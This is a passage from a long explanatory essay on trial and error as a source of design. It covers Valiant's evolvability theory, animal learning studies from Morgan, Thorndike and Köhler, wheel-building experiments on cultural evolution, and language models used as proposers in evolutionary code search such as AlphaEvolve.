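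The method is also unusually easy to spread over many computers. Each machine can recreate the random changes the others tried, so they only need to exchange scores. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes, compared with about 11 hours on 18 cores. The networks were small by current standards, and the methods may compare differently at larger sizes.

### What selection can learn in a reasonable time

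The slope formulas show how selection can improve a program, but they don't say which tasks it could master with realistic resources. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to answer this. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats an organism as a rule that responds to conditions. There are n conditions, each of which is either present or absent, such as whether a cell is making a particular protein. For every combination x there is a best response f(x), which is +1 or −1, and the organism's actual response is r(x). Its performance is

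Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x)

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, one that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a limited number of situations. If any mutants do clearly better than the current organism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the process picks at random from the current organism and the mutants that do about as well. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to a perfect score for any rule in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only polynomially. If n is the number of conditions, the population, the number of generations and the number of situations may grow like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. For 100 conditions, n² is only 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is as infeasible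 as the all-or-nothing search for 100 bits.

Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond only if all of these conditions are present" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. Suppose the right rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3. An organism that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. If a mutation makes it require condition 1, it is wrong in 3/8. Adding condition 2 reduces this to 1/8, and adding condition 3 eliminates the errors. Even requiring an irrelevant condition 4 would reduce the starting rule's errors to 1/2, and a later mutation could swap it for one of the right conditions. With n possible conditions, there are only about n² ways to add, remove or swap one, so a population of moderate size can try them all.

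Parity functions behave very differently. The right response depends on whether an odd number of conditions in some hidden set are present. If the hidden set contains conditions 1 and 2, a cell should respond when exactly one of them is present. A cell that responds whenever condition 1 is present is right in two of the four possible combinations, the same as a cell that always responds. With n conditions, any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all combinations, so every wrong parity rule scores 0, even one that has half the hidden set right.

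More complicated rules don't help much. The squared scores of any rule against all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to 1, so no rule can score above 0.01 against more than 10,000 of them. With 100 conditions, an organism could test an enormous number of rules without finding one that does noticeably better than chance.

Parity functions are nevertheless easy to learn from individual examples. If a learner knows which conditions were present in each case and what the right response was, each example gives an equation about the hidden set. For 100 conditions, a little over 100 examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the equations in about a million steps. In Valiant's model, selection depends only on each organism's total score, so it can't compare individual cases this way. He proved that everything evolvable in his sense is learnable, and parity functions show that the reverse is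 false.

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a more exact description of what is evolvable by showing in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning through correlational statistical queries, as Kanade (2011) recounts in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. In this kind of learning, the learner can propose a rule and ask roughly how well it agrees with the right one, but can ask nothing else about the examples. Evolution in Valiant's model can do no more than this because it receives only scores. More surprisingly, Feldman showed that any efficient learning method of this kind can be turned into an evolutionary process.

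Real organisms may not be able to carry out every such process. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* (2013) notes that Feldman's general method may need arbitrarily complicated ways of representing the rules. The method also depends on allowing small losses in performance along the way. Feldman's result therefore shows what a suitable system of mutations could achieve, but gives no reason to think that DNA provides one.

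Feldman (2011), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that even simple "all of these conditions" rules are not evolvable if the process must cope with any possible pattern of frequencies. He constructed patterns in which no group of up to a third of the relevant conditions helps predict the right response.

He then showed that a different test removes the problem. Genes can produce intermediate amounts of a protein, so r can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the penalty for an error is (f − r)², it expands to

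1 − 2fr + r²

The middle term measures agreement with the right response, as before. The last term depends only on how strongly the organism responds and how often each combination occurs, so it gives the score some information about the environment that agreement alone lacks. With this penalty, the "all of these conditions" rules can evolve without performance ever getting worse, however often each combination occurs. So can rules that add up weighted evidence and respond when the total is above a threshold, provided few cases fall too close to the threshold.

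Valiant accepts that large parity functions look unnatural in biology, and he takes this as a prediction of the theory, since evolution should not depend on rules it can't reach. He suggests that evolution proceeds through a series of targets, each within reach because of what earlier stages produced. This is close to Minsky's proposal for a series of gradually harder problems. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reports that few researchers have checked in simulations whether the rules that are evolvable in theory actually evolve.

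### Can evolution learn how to vary?

All these results take the system of mutations as given. In 2016 the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution can also improve this system, so that useful variants become more likely. Watson (2017), in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, gives the example of an animal's legs. If the front and back legs vary separately, making the animal taller takes at least two mutations, and having only one may be worse than having neither. If both pairs grow under the same control, a single mutation can lengthen all four legs. Past selection can therefore change which bodies a single mutation can produce.

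Watson's main claim concerns gene-regulation networks, in which genes increase or reduce one another's activity. If selection favours high activity in both gene A and gene B, a mutation that makes A stimulate B will tend to help. If it favours high activity in A but low activity in B, a mutation that makes A suppress B will tend to help instead. Over time, the connections come to match the combinations that selection has favoured. Neural networks can learn in a similar way through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Neither process needs anyone to decide what the connections should represent.

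Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether such a network could produce useful bodies that selection had never favoured. They simulated insect-like creatures with four features, such as antennae, wings and a tail. A network of genes turned an embryo's starting pattern into an adult, whose fitness depended on how closely it matched the current target body. The eight target bodies combined the same set of parts in different ways. The population evolved with only three of these targets, and the current target switched among them at regular intervals.

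The researchers then kept the evolved connections fixed, gave the network random starting patterns and recorded which adults it produced. A network that had only memorised its past would produce just the three familiar bodies, while one that had learned their common structure would also produce some of the other five. Networks were more likely to produce the unseen bodies if the environment had been noisy or if connections between genes reduced fitness. Machine-learning engineers similarly add noise and penalise large or numerous connections to stop a network from memorising its training examples. Kouvaris and colleagues had predicted these effects from learning theory, which is better evidence for the analogy than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

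However, the researchers built the shared structure into the targets and scored the creatures by how close they came to a specified body, much as Dawkins did with his phrase. *How to fit in* (2020) also criticises earlier models for using assumptions that suit artificial neural networks but not real genes. In its own simulations, which don't allow negative concentrations of gene products, cells could still sometimes respond well to conditions their ancestors had never met.

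Evidence from living organisms is less direct. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (2024) describes experiments in which several species of *Pheidole* ants produced a "supersoldier" caste in the laboratory, although the ability seems to have gone unused for 45 to 60 million years. This suggests that development can preserve an old solution for that long, but it doesn't show that the ants' gene networks can produce good new ones, which is the more interesting part of Watson and Szathmáry's claim.

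Sharing mathematics with learning doesn't give natural selection foresight. Selection can't favour a connection because it will be useful in a million years. Kouvaris and colleagues agree, but argue that learning systems have no foresight either. A neural network recognises a new photograph of a cat by using regularities in old photographs, which works because the new one resembles them. On their account, evolution prepares for new environments only so far as these share a structure with past ones. If that structure changes, the same connections could make the right variants harder to produce. The lack of foresight therefore counts against the claim that evolution plans ahead, which Watson explicitly denies even while calling evolution smart.

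*Natural Induction* (2024) raises a different doubt, about whether natural selection deserves the credit. It describes purely physical networks whose connections slowly give way under strain. These networks get better at settling into good arrangements without reproduction or selection. On this view, the ability to learn comes from the changing network, and selection is only one of several processes that can adjust it. Darwin's theory doesn't cover such networks, but in the gene simulations selection still determined which connections were kept, so it seems fairer to credit the network and selection together.

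## Trial and error in animals, people and cultures

### A terrier at a garden gate

An animal that learns by trial and error keeps its successes as habits, whereas natural selection keeps them as genes. The standard example is Lloyd Morgan's dog Tony, a young fox terrier, and Morgan left an unusually full record of how the habit formed. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he describes an iron gate with upright bars five or six inches apart and a low wall and similar railings on either side. Tony could reach the latch with his head, and when he lifted it, the gate swung open under its own weight.

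At first Tony ran up and down the wall for three or four minutes, putting his head between the bars in one place after another to look at the road. Eventually he happened to put his head under the latch. He had already started looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate opening and ran through. After that, Morgan always waited for Tony to open the gate himself. Tony tried the wrong gaps less and less often, but he needed about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks before he went straight to the latch.

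Morgan's rule, now known as Morgan's canon, was to never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. Here he thought an association between a place and getting out was enough. He still called Tony's behaviour intelligent, because the dog had profited from experience, but he denied that it was reasoning, which for him meant analysing how the means produced the end.

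Morgan's games with a rubber ball are better evidence, because he changed the task after Tony had learned it. He threw the ball into a corner so that it bounced off the left-hand wall, and within four days Tony learned a short cut to meet it. On the fifth day Morgan bounced it off the other wall. Tony took his usual short cut and then searched for eleven minutes without finding the ball. He needed several more days to learn the new short cut, and was lost again when Morgan went back to the old throw. Tony never learned to predict the bounce from the direction of the throw. By the definitions used here, he had some competence at catching rebounds but very little comprehension of them.

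Repeated success doesn't always lead to improvement. One of Morgan's students watched a staghound that got into a yard by scratching all over the door until a paw happened to hit the latch. After about three years of doing this, the dog was no quicker than at the start and still hadn't learned which of its movements worked.

The philosopher L. T. Hobhouse thought Morgan's line between intelligence and reason was arbitrary. A horse can learn to lift a latch, and a man can explain the latch to a child, but a physicist might say that the man doesn't understand it unless he sees that it is a lever. Hobhouse concluded that understanding is a matter of degree, much as Dennett does. Morgan replied that the animals showed no analysis, and quoted Hobhouse's own observations in support. A dog and an elephant, for example, had learned to push back a bolt but apparently never grasped that they had to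 get it clear of the staple.

### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Edward Thorndike wanted experiments in place of anecdotes, and complained in his 1898 monograph *Animal Intelligence* that most books on the subject gave a eulogy of animals rather than a psychology. He shut hungry cats in wooden cages about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with food in sight outside. A cat could get out by pulling a loop of cord, pressing a lever or standing on a platform, and some cages required two or more such acts. The cat clawed around until it happened to do the right thing. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again.

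In one of the easier boxes, one of Thorndike's cats took 160, 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds to escape on its first five trials. By the end of 24 trials, it was getting out in six or seven seconds. Thorndike argued that if the cat had worked out how the loop opened the door, its times should have dropped suddenly and stayed low. The slow, irregular decline suggested instead that each escape strengthened the successful movement a little, while the useless ones faded. His cats learned nothing useful from watching another cat escape.

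Under the law of effect, actions that an animal finds satisfying become more likely when the situation recurs, and actions that lead to discomfort become less likely. The policy-gradient rule used to train machines formalizes the first half of this law.

In a few boxes, Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. Cats learned to do this too, and over time the lick often shrank to a vestige. Licking has no mechanical connection to a door, so the cats can only have learned that the door opened after they licked. These boxes are strong evidence for the law of effect but poor evidence that cats can't reason, because the cats had nothing to reason about. The ordinary boxes had the same problem to a lesser degree, since a cat inside could not easily see how a loop was connected to a bolt.

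### Sudden solutions in apes and pigeons

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler made this objection to Thorndike, and designed problems in which the animal could see everything it needed. He worked with chimpanzees on Tenerife from 1913 and described the results in *The Mentality of Apes*. In one test, he hung a banana from the roof in a corner, out of reach, and left a wooden box in the middle of the room. All six chimpanzees tried jumping for the banana. One of them, Sultan, soon gave up and paced about. He then stopped in front of the box, tipped it over and over towards the banana, climbed on it and jumped. The episode took about five minutes, but only a few seconds passed between his pause at the box and his first bite of the banana.

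Köhler called this insight. Sultan's behaviour changed abruptly, ran smoothly from beginning to end and suited the layout of the problem. Thorndike had said reasoning would look like this, but he had failed to find it in cats.

However, Köhler didn't know everything his apes had done before he met them. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees a similar problem, pulling in food with a stick. Most failed. After three days of playing with sticks, they all solved it quickly, although nobody had rewarded them for raking anything in. So experience seems to matter a great deal, even when the solution comes suddenly.

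In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues tried to produce the same sort of sudden solution in pigeons whose histories they controlled. They taught the birds to push a small box towards a green spot, with no banana present. Separately, they taught them to climb onto a fixed box under a toy banana and peck the banana for food. They also left the banana out of reach with no box available until the birds stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung in one place and the box stood in another. The pigeons looked back and forth between them, then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it, in about a minute.

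Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck but not to push did not solve the problem. Others that had learned to push the box, but not towards a particular target, pushed it around aimlessly. Epstein proposed that the successful birds treated the banana like the green spot, as something to push towards. Once the box was under the banana, they were looking at the scene in which they had learned to climb.

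The experiment shows that a sudden and apparently thoughtful solution can come from combining habits learned separately by trial and error. It doesn't show that Sultan solved his problem this way, since no one had trained him on the parts as the pigeons were trained. The law of effect alone doesn't explain the pigeons' success either, because the researchers had never rewarded the full sequence. Epstein needed further principles to explain how the pigeons combined the habits.

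A good test of comprehension would show whether the pigeons knew why they needed the box. Cook and Fowler ran a similar experiment in 2014 and concluded that their birds did not treat pushing as a means to an end.

### Why an explanation of intelligence needs something unintelligent

By the 1970s many psychologists thought the law of effect was finished as a general theory of behaviour. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away*, argues that they could not do without something like it. He begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything". Valéry meant two parts of one person, one that makes up combinations and one that recognises which are valuable. He thought genius owed much more to the second.

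Valéry's picture may be accurate, but it doesn't explain genius. Recognising a brilliant idea already takes intelligence, so a theory that puts someone who can do this in the inventor's head leaves intelligence unexplained. So does a theory in which the mind "sees" the solution or "understands" the situation, unless it says how. An explanation of intelligence must eventually break it down into parts that have none, as Turing's account of the clerk did.

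Dennett thinks behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner were attached to the law of effect because it satisfies this requirement. An animal behaves in various ways, the consequences make some behaviours more frequent, and well-adapted behaviour appears without an inner agent that already knew what would work. In Dennett's view, Skinner was wrong to assume that selection must always act on visible behaviour.

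The requirement is convincing, but it doesn't follow that every unintelligent part of a mind works by trial and selection. An adding machine doesn't guess and check, and neither does backpropagation. Dennett can reply that such mechanisms need an origin, and that tracing their origins back must eventually lead to a process that required no designer. That is a good reply about where intelligence ultimately comes from, but it is less useful to a psychologist who wants to know how a particular person solved a particular problem, since the person might have solved it entirely by calculation.

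### Chomsky against Skinner

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known case against Skinner in a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, which tried to explain speech by the principles that worked for rats and pigeons in the laboratory. Chomsky argued that these principles lose their meaning when applied to speech. In the laboratory, a stimulus is something definite, such as a light that the experimenter switches on. But a person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it hangs too low. Skinner would have to say that each remark was a response to a different property of the painting. Because he could identify that property only after hearing the remark, his theory could not predict what the person would say.

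Chomsky found the same problem with reward. Skinner wrote that people can find it rewarding to talk to themselves, or to write for readers they will never meet. If reward can include anything a person might like, saying that people repeat what was rewarding is close to saying that they do what they want. Chomsky also stressed that people constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them. No one can have rewarded a sentence that has never been spoken, and children learn their language without adults carefully rewarding each correct form.

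Dennett accepts much of this. In a later essay, "Skinner Skinned", he gives the example of a man who hands his wallet to a robber. The man has never been robbed before, so no past reward can have taught him to do it. Skinner could say that this is an instance of some more general behaviour that has been rewarded, but unless he can say beforehand which one, he is only assuming that his theory is true.

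Dennett keeps the principle but applies it to actions that people consider before they move. People can then do something they have never done before, because they can consider several possible actions and reject most of them. Both the variants and the test are inside the head, and only the selected action is visible. The grammatical abilities that Chomsky thought children are born with also need an explanation, and Dennett looks for it in natural selection. His account deals with novelty much better than Skinner's, but it is still only an outline, because it gives no evidence that children actually learn grammar by proposing rules and testing them, and the inner trials are much harder to observe than a cat's.

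### Four kinds of creature

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett arranged these ideas into a series of four imagined creatures. Genes fix the behaviour of Darwinian creatures, and those whose behaviour suits their environment poorly die. Skinnerian creatures can try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, as Thorndike's cats did. This is faster because one animal can test many actions, but a single bad trial can still kill it.

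Popperian creatures test possible actions in an inner model of the world before they act. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said this lets our hypotheses die in our place. An animal that imagines stepping off a ledge and feels afraid has run a trial without falling. The test can be very simple, but it has to use some information about the real world, which must come from evolution or earlier learning. If the information is wrong, the creature will reject good actions and try bad ones.

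Gregorian creatures also use tools that others made, including words and methods of calculation. They are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who argued that a well-designed tool gives intelligence to its user. A child with scissors can make cuts that would otherwise take great skill, and a child who knows long division can solve problems that nobody in many earlier societies could.

These stages are idealised, and most real animals probably combine several of them. They show why a sudden solution proves little on its own. While Sultan paused in front of the box, he could have imagined several attempts, made a single calculation or found the answer by luck, and an observer would have seen the same behaviour in each case.

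The psychologist Donald Campbell had worked out a similar scheme in 1960. He argued that every real gain in knowledge depends originally on blind variation and selective retention, his name for trial and selection. Animals and people have many shortcuts around this process, but Campbell thought it had produced the shortcuts too and continued at some level within them.

Campbell's short cuts include what he called vicarious selectors, tests that stand in for a slower or more dangerous one. For example, a taste for sweetness helps an animal pick out nourishing foods without eating everything and seeing whether it survives. Natural selection kept that taste because, over many generations, sweet foods tended to contain energy. Selectors can be nested. An animal can test a thought about where to find fruit against a memory, which came from tasting, and its sense of taste came from evolution. Only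 the outermost test is survival. Each inner test saves time but can mislead, as sweetness does when someone eats saccharin.

Campbell's claim about origins is easier to accept than his claim that every short cut still contains blind variation. A person who uses long division doesn't seem to guess. Insisting that the guesses are hidden in the neurons makes the claim very hard to test. Cases with records of both the variants and the amount of understanding are more informative.

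### An experiment with a wheel

Human technology is a useful case to study because many people can work on the same tool over time. Some researchers think bows, kayaks and houses depend mainly on our ability to reason about causes. Others think people gradually accumulated small improvements that they often didn't understand.

Derex and colleagues (2019) tested the second idea in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Each student's pay depended partly on how well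 the next one did.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia, or how hard the wheel is to set spinning, is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The centre of mass matters because a wheel that is heavier at the top and on the downhill side gets a better start. Moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin, so there is some trade-off between the two.

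After their five attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. This tests one part of comprehension.

On their last attempts, the first students in the chains built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, taking about 29 seconds to cover the metre. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The best possible speed was around 154, so the chains had achieved more than 70 per cent of the possible improvement. But the students' understanding of the wheels apparently had not improved, as the average test score was 4.60 out of 10 at the start and 4.47 at the end.

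In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory, which had little effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Fifteen received a theory about inertia, and they mostly tried balanced wheels with the weights close to the centre. They then did better than other students on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass. The partly correct theory had led them to stop exploring designs from which they might have learned about the centre of mass.

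The experiment is good evidence that a group can improve a device without its members understanding it better, but not that they improved it blindly. Each chain had only 25 attempts, about one for every 830 possible arrangements, yet most got close to the best speed. Derex and colleagues found that students concentrated on wheels that were balanced or heavier towards the top and downhill side, sensible places to look. The researchers think this focus certainly sped up the improvement, though they couldn't tell whether it came from schooling, experience with similar objects or some built-in sense of how things move.

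Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes the researcher Olivier Morin, who similarly says that an imperfect understanding of technology isn't the same as none. Derex and Boyd replied to another critic that they had never claimed reasoning plays no role in cumulative culture. The dispute is therefore about how much understanding people need, and whether it grows as their tools improve.

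### Did the test miss what people knew?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, thought the understanding test was at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, his account of the dispute, points out that one of the three possible answers for each pair of wheels, "no difference", was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time, which would have lowered their scores.

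The flaw would have affected the first students as well as the last, so it doesn't by itself explain why the scores stayed flat. But it could have made the test too crude to detect a modest improvement. Osiurak and his colleagues rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests, each with 24 questions and four possible answers. They also tested a control group that had never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased along with speed.

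Osiurak attributes this to technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words, and apply what one has learned to a new situation. But using better wheels may have improved people's understanding, rather than the other way round. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, note that people in the Lyon study who worked with the wheel without help from predecessors also came to understand it better than people who hadn't used it. Trial and error can evidently produce some comprehension as well as competence, so a correlation between the two doesn't show which came first.

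Högberg and colleagues ran their own version in Gothenburg, with 90 participants in 18 chains. The wheels again became faster. The speed of a participant's wheel was unrelated to their score on the original kind of test, but it was related to the quality of the theory they wrote for their successors. The researchers scored these theories from 0 to 4 by how well they covered the two principles, and the scores rose over the first four generations. They explain the test result by saying that the experiment trains people to build wheels but then tests whether they can compare them, which is a different skill.

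This criticism is reasonable, and it weakens the claim that the Lille students learned nothing. But each participant had read the previous one's theory, so they could have copied a good explanation and improved it slightly, as they could with a good wheel. They could also have looked at the fastest wheel so far and described where its weights were. Better theories show that the chain had accumulated more accurate statements, but it is harder to say how well each writer understood them.

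The dispute is hard to settle partly because the two sides mean different things by causal understanding. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes says that Osiurak and his colleagues sometimes treat technical reasoning as ordinary reasoning about physical things and sometimes as a special kind of thinking. If it is ordinary reasoning, experiments that detect it show only that modern Western people think when they use tools. Heyes is just as critical of the other side, because it defines copying by its results and says little about what happens in the copier's mind. She adds that children in Vanuatu copy the unnecessary steps in a procedure more faithfully than American children do, so the balance between copying and reasoning may differ between societies.

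### What Hadza bow makers know

Students moving sliders on a screen are a poor substitute for people who depend on what they make. Some of the Gothenburg participants didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. The Hadza of northern Tanzania are a better case, because they hunt for much of their meat with bows they make themselves. Boys as young as three start imitating their elders' bow making.

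Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. The researchers asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise it made. One question was about draw weight, the force needed to pull the string back, and another was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have found.

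The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no one stood out as much more knowledgeable than the rest. If decades of making and using bows gradually taught men how bows work, we would expect the older men to have known more.

The study addresses the complaint that the wheel experiment was too artificial, and its results fall between the two positions. Robert Boyd, who worked on both studies, says that a technology as complex as the bow can evolve with only partial causal understanding. Harris thinks the rival theories are compatible, since some features of the bow seem to depend on knowing how it works. The interviews have the same limit as the wheel tests. A man may be able to feel that a bow is wrong and correct it without being able to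 say what a greater brace height would do.

Even a partial understanding may matter most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by following inherited steps whose purpose they don't know. This works as long as the plant and the materials stay the same. If they have to use a different material, someone who knows what each step is for can judge which ones to change, while everyone else has to return to trial and error and risk being poisoned. Morgan changed Tony's ball, but neither the Lille nor the Gothenburg experiment changed the wheel or the track halfway through a chain, so they don't show how well the students could have adapted.

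## Where proposals come from, from random mutation to language models

### Are human guesses blind?

The students in Lille sped up their search by focusing on sensible arrangements, which seems to contradict Campbell's claim that new knowledge ultimately depends on blind variation. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected in 1998 that creative people's knowledge makes good ideas more likely to occur to them, so their variation is not entirely blind.

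The discovery of how DNA's bases pair combined trial and error with prior knowledge. In 1953 the biologist James Watson moved cardboard cut-outs of the four bases around on his desk until he saw that two pairs, adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine, had the same overall shape. Four bases can form only ten kinds of pair, counting a base paired with its own kind, so he could easily try them all. But it took a lot of knowledge to reduce the problem to those ten. X-ray photographs had suggested a helix, and a colleague had just told him that the textbook shapes he had been using for the bases were wrong.

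Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist who defended Campbell's theory for decades, came to accept that blindness is a matter of degree. In 2013 he proposed a measure that multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

sightedness = p × u × v

Here p is the probability that the idea occurs to the person, u is how useful it is, and v is how much the person already knows about its usefulness. The answer to a long division problem scores 1. If a very useful idea has an even chance of occurring to someone who can't tell whether it will work, it scores 0.5 × 1 × 0, or 0, and counts as completely blind.

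This makes Campbell's claim easier to defend, but also less interesting. Suppose an expert's hunches are right one time in ten and a novice's one time in a thousand. If neither can tell beforehand which hunches are right, both count as blind on Simonton's measure, although the expert will need far fewer trials. The expert's variation is not blind by the definition used here, because her hunches carry information about what will succeed. Campbell could reply that she got this information from earlier trials, her own or other people's. That may be true, but someone designing a search still needs to know how often its proposals succeed and how much they vary.

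### Better proposals

A language model trained on human code can make changes that Friedberg's machine would almost never have found, such as replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one and adjusting the rest of the program to match.

Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, recorded how many of a model's proposals were usable. Their system evolved programs that predict missing connections in a network, such as unrecorded friendships, and a search can't learn much from programs that don't run. When Google's Gemini models wrote the proposals, 82 per cent were new programs that passed an automatic check for errors and finished in time. With smaller, freely available Qwen models, 36 per cent were. These figures don't measure how good the programs were.

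Training can also make a large difference to a model's proposals. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2027) kept the evolutionary search the same and changed the proposer. The candidates were rules for trading futures contracts, scored by their average return divided by how much their returns varied. Each search could test 1,000 rules, and the researchers then scored the best one on later market data. When an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters proposed the changes, the winning rules averaged −0.22 on the later data. After special training, the same model's winners averaged 0.45, compared with 0.35 for hand-designed random code edits. The researchers treat the difference between 0.45 and 0.35 as descriptive, but the trained model found good rules significantly faster during the search.

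The training taught the model to control the size of its changes. Siper and colleagues measured size as the share of hours in which the new rule gave different trading signals from the old one. This addresses Minsky's mesa phenomenon, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding the words "low", "medium" or "high" to the training examples had almost no effect on the size of the model's changes (a correlation of 0.02). When the labels came from measured behaviour and the researchers rewarded changes of the right size, the correlation rose to 0.82.

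### But fewer kinds of them

Informed proposals have a disadvantage too. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a language model to change a small program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. The programs steered an agent around a grid, and they compared the programs' structures, ignoring the specific conditions and actions. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is food on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing".

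The main experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87 per cent of the chains, the language model produced fewer than 20 different structures, so over 93 per cent of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. The median chain had about 10. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of a program with a randomly generated one, produced about 143 structures per chain from the same starting programs. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs indefinitely.

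The wording of the instruction strongly affected how many structures the model produced, in ways that were hard to predict. When asked for "exploratory modifications", the model averaged 140 structures, about as many as random mutation. It averaged 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". Other models also varied, from as few as one structure for Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 for GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on, although the researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and instruction.

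Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs to see what they did, so most of the 143 structures from random mutation may have been useless. The language model may return to the same few structures because people often write programs that way, often for good reasons. In a search with selection, the prompt also changes as better programs appear, which could push the model towards new structures. But a model left to revise its own work can't be relied on for variety, and designers of evolutionary systems usually add a way to maintain it.

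### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It grew out of FunSearch, an earlier system where a language model rewrote one short function inside a program that people had designed. One of FunSearch's problems was to choose as many points as possible, with no three on a line, from an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each dimension, or 6,561 points in all. The function gave each point a priority, and the surrounding program added points in that order, skipping any that would form a line with two already chosen. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, and the previous best was 496.

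AlphaEvolve can edit whole programs and uses more capable models, so thousands of proposals can be enough where FunSearch used millions. One of its tasks was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person writes a starting program and a test, which checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square and then adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of every program it has scored. To start a round, it picks one program as the parent and a few others for inspiration, then puts their code and scores into a prompt with a description of the problem.

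The language model reads this and proposes an edit, usually by giving a piece of existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. It can run quick tests first to screen out programs that plainly don't work. The new program and its score go into the database, and the next round begins. Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents, so selection is cumulative.

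The database also keeps the programs varied. It divides them into groups, called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, so one early success can't take over the whole population. It can also keep the best program of each kind, such as the best fast one and the best slow one, even if another kind scores higher.

Vlaskin and Altmann built a smaller system with the same design and published its settings. It usually chose parents from the ten best programs so far, but 1 per cent of the time it picked from all the programs at random. Half of the prompts were instructions to change one program, and half were instructions to combine three. Ten populations of programs evolved separately for the first 200 steps and then merged. A run with Gemini that produced about 1,000 accepted programs cost $52.50.

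That run used only ten networks to score its programs. On 580 other networks, the best evolved program ranked a real missing link above a false one 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for the best of four human-designed methods. Since these networks weren't used to evolve the program, it must rely on something that many networks have in common. The evolved programs used many of the same ideas as the human ones but chose and combined them differently.

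In many of these searches, the language model edits a program that itself runs a search. A circle-packing program might try thousands of slightly different arrangements before returning the best. The model's edits determine how the program searches, and the program makes the much larger number of blind trials by ordinary computation.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's most widely reported result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 tables that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 tables in 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when each entry is itself a large table. AlphaEvolve found the method by improving a program that searches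 for multiplication methods by gradient descent, so the discovery combined evolutionary search with gradient descent.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. In one, it found a way to fit 593 spheres around another of the same size in 11 dimensions so that they all touch it, one more than the previous record. Outside mathematics, it found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and it sped up part of the training of the models it runs on.

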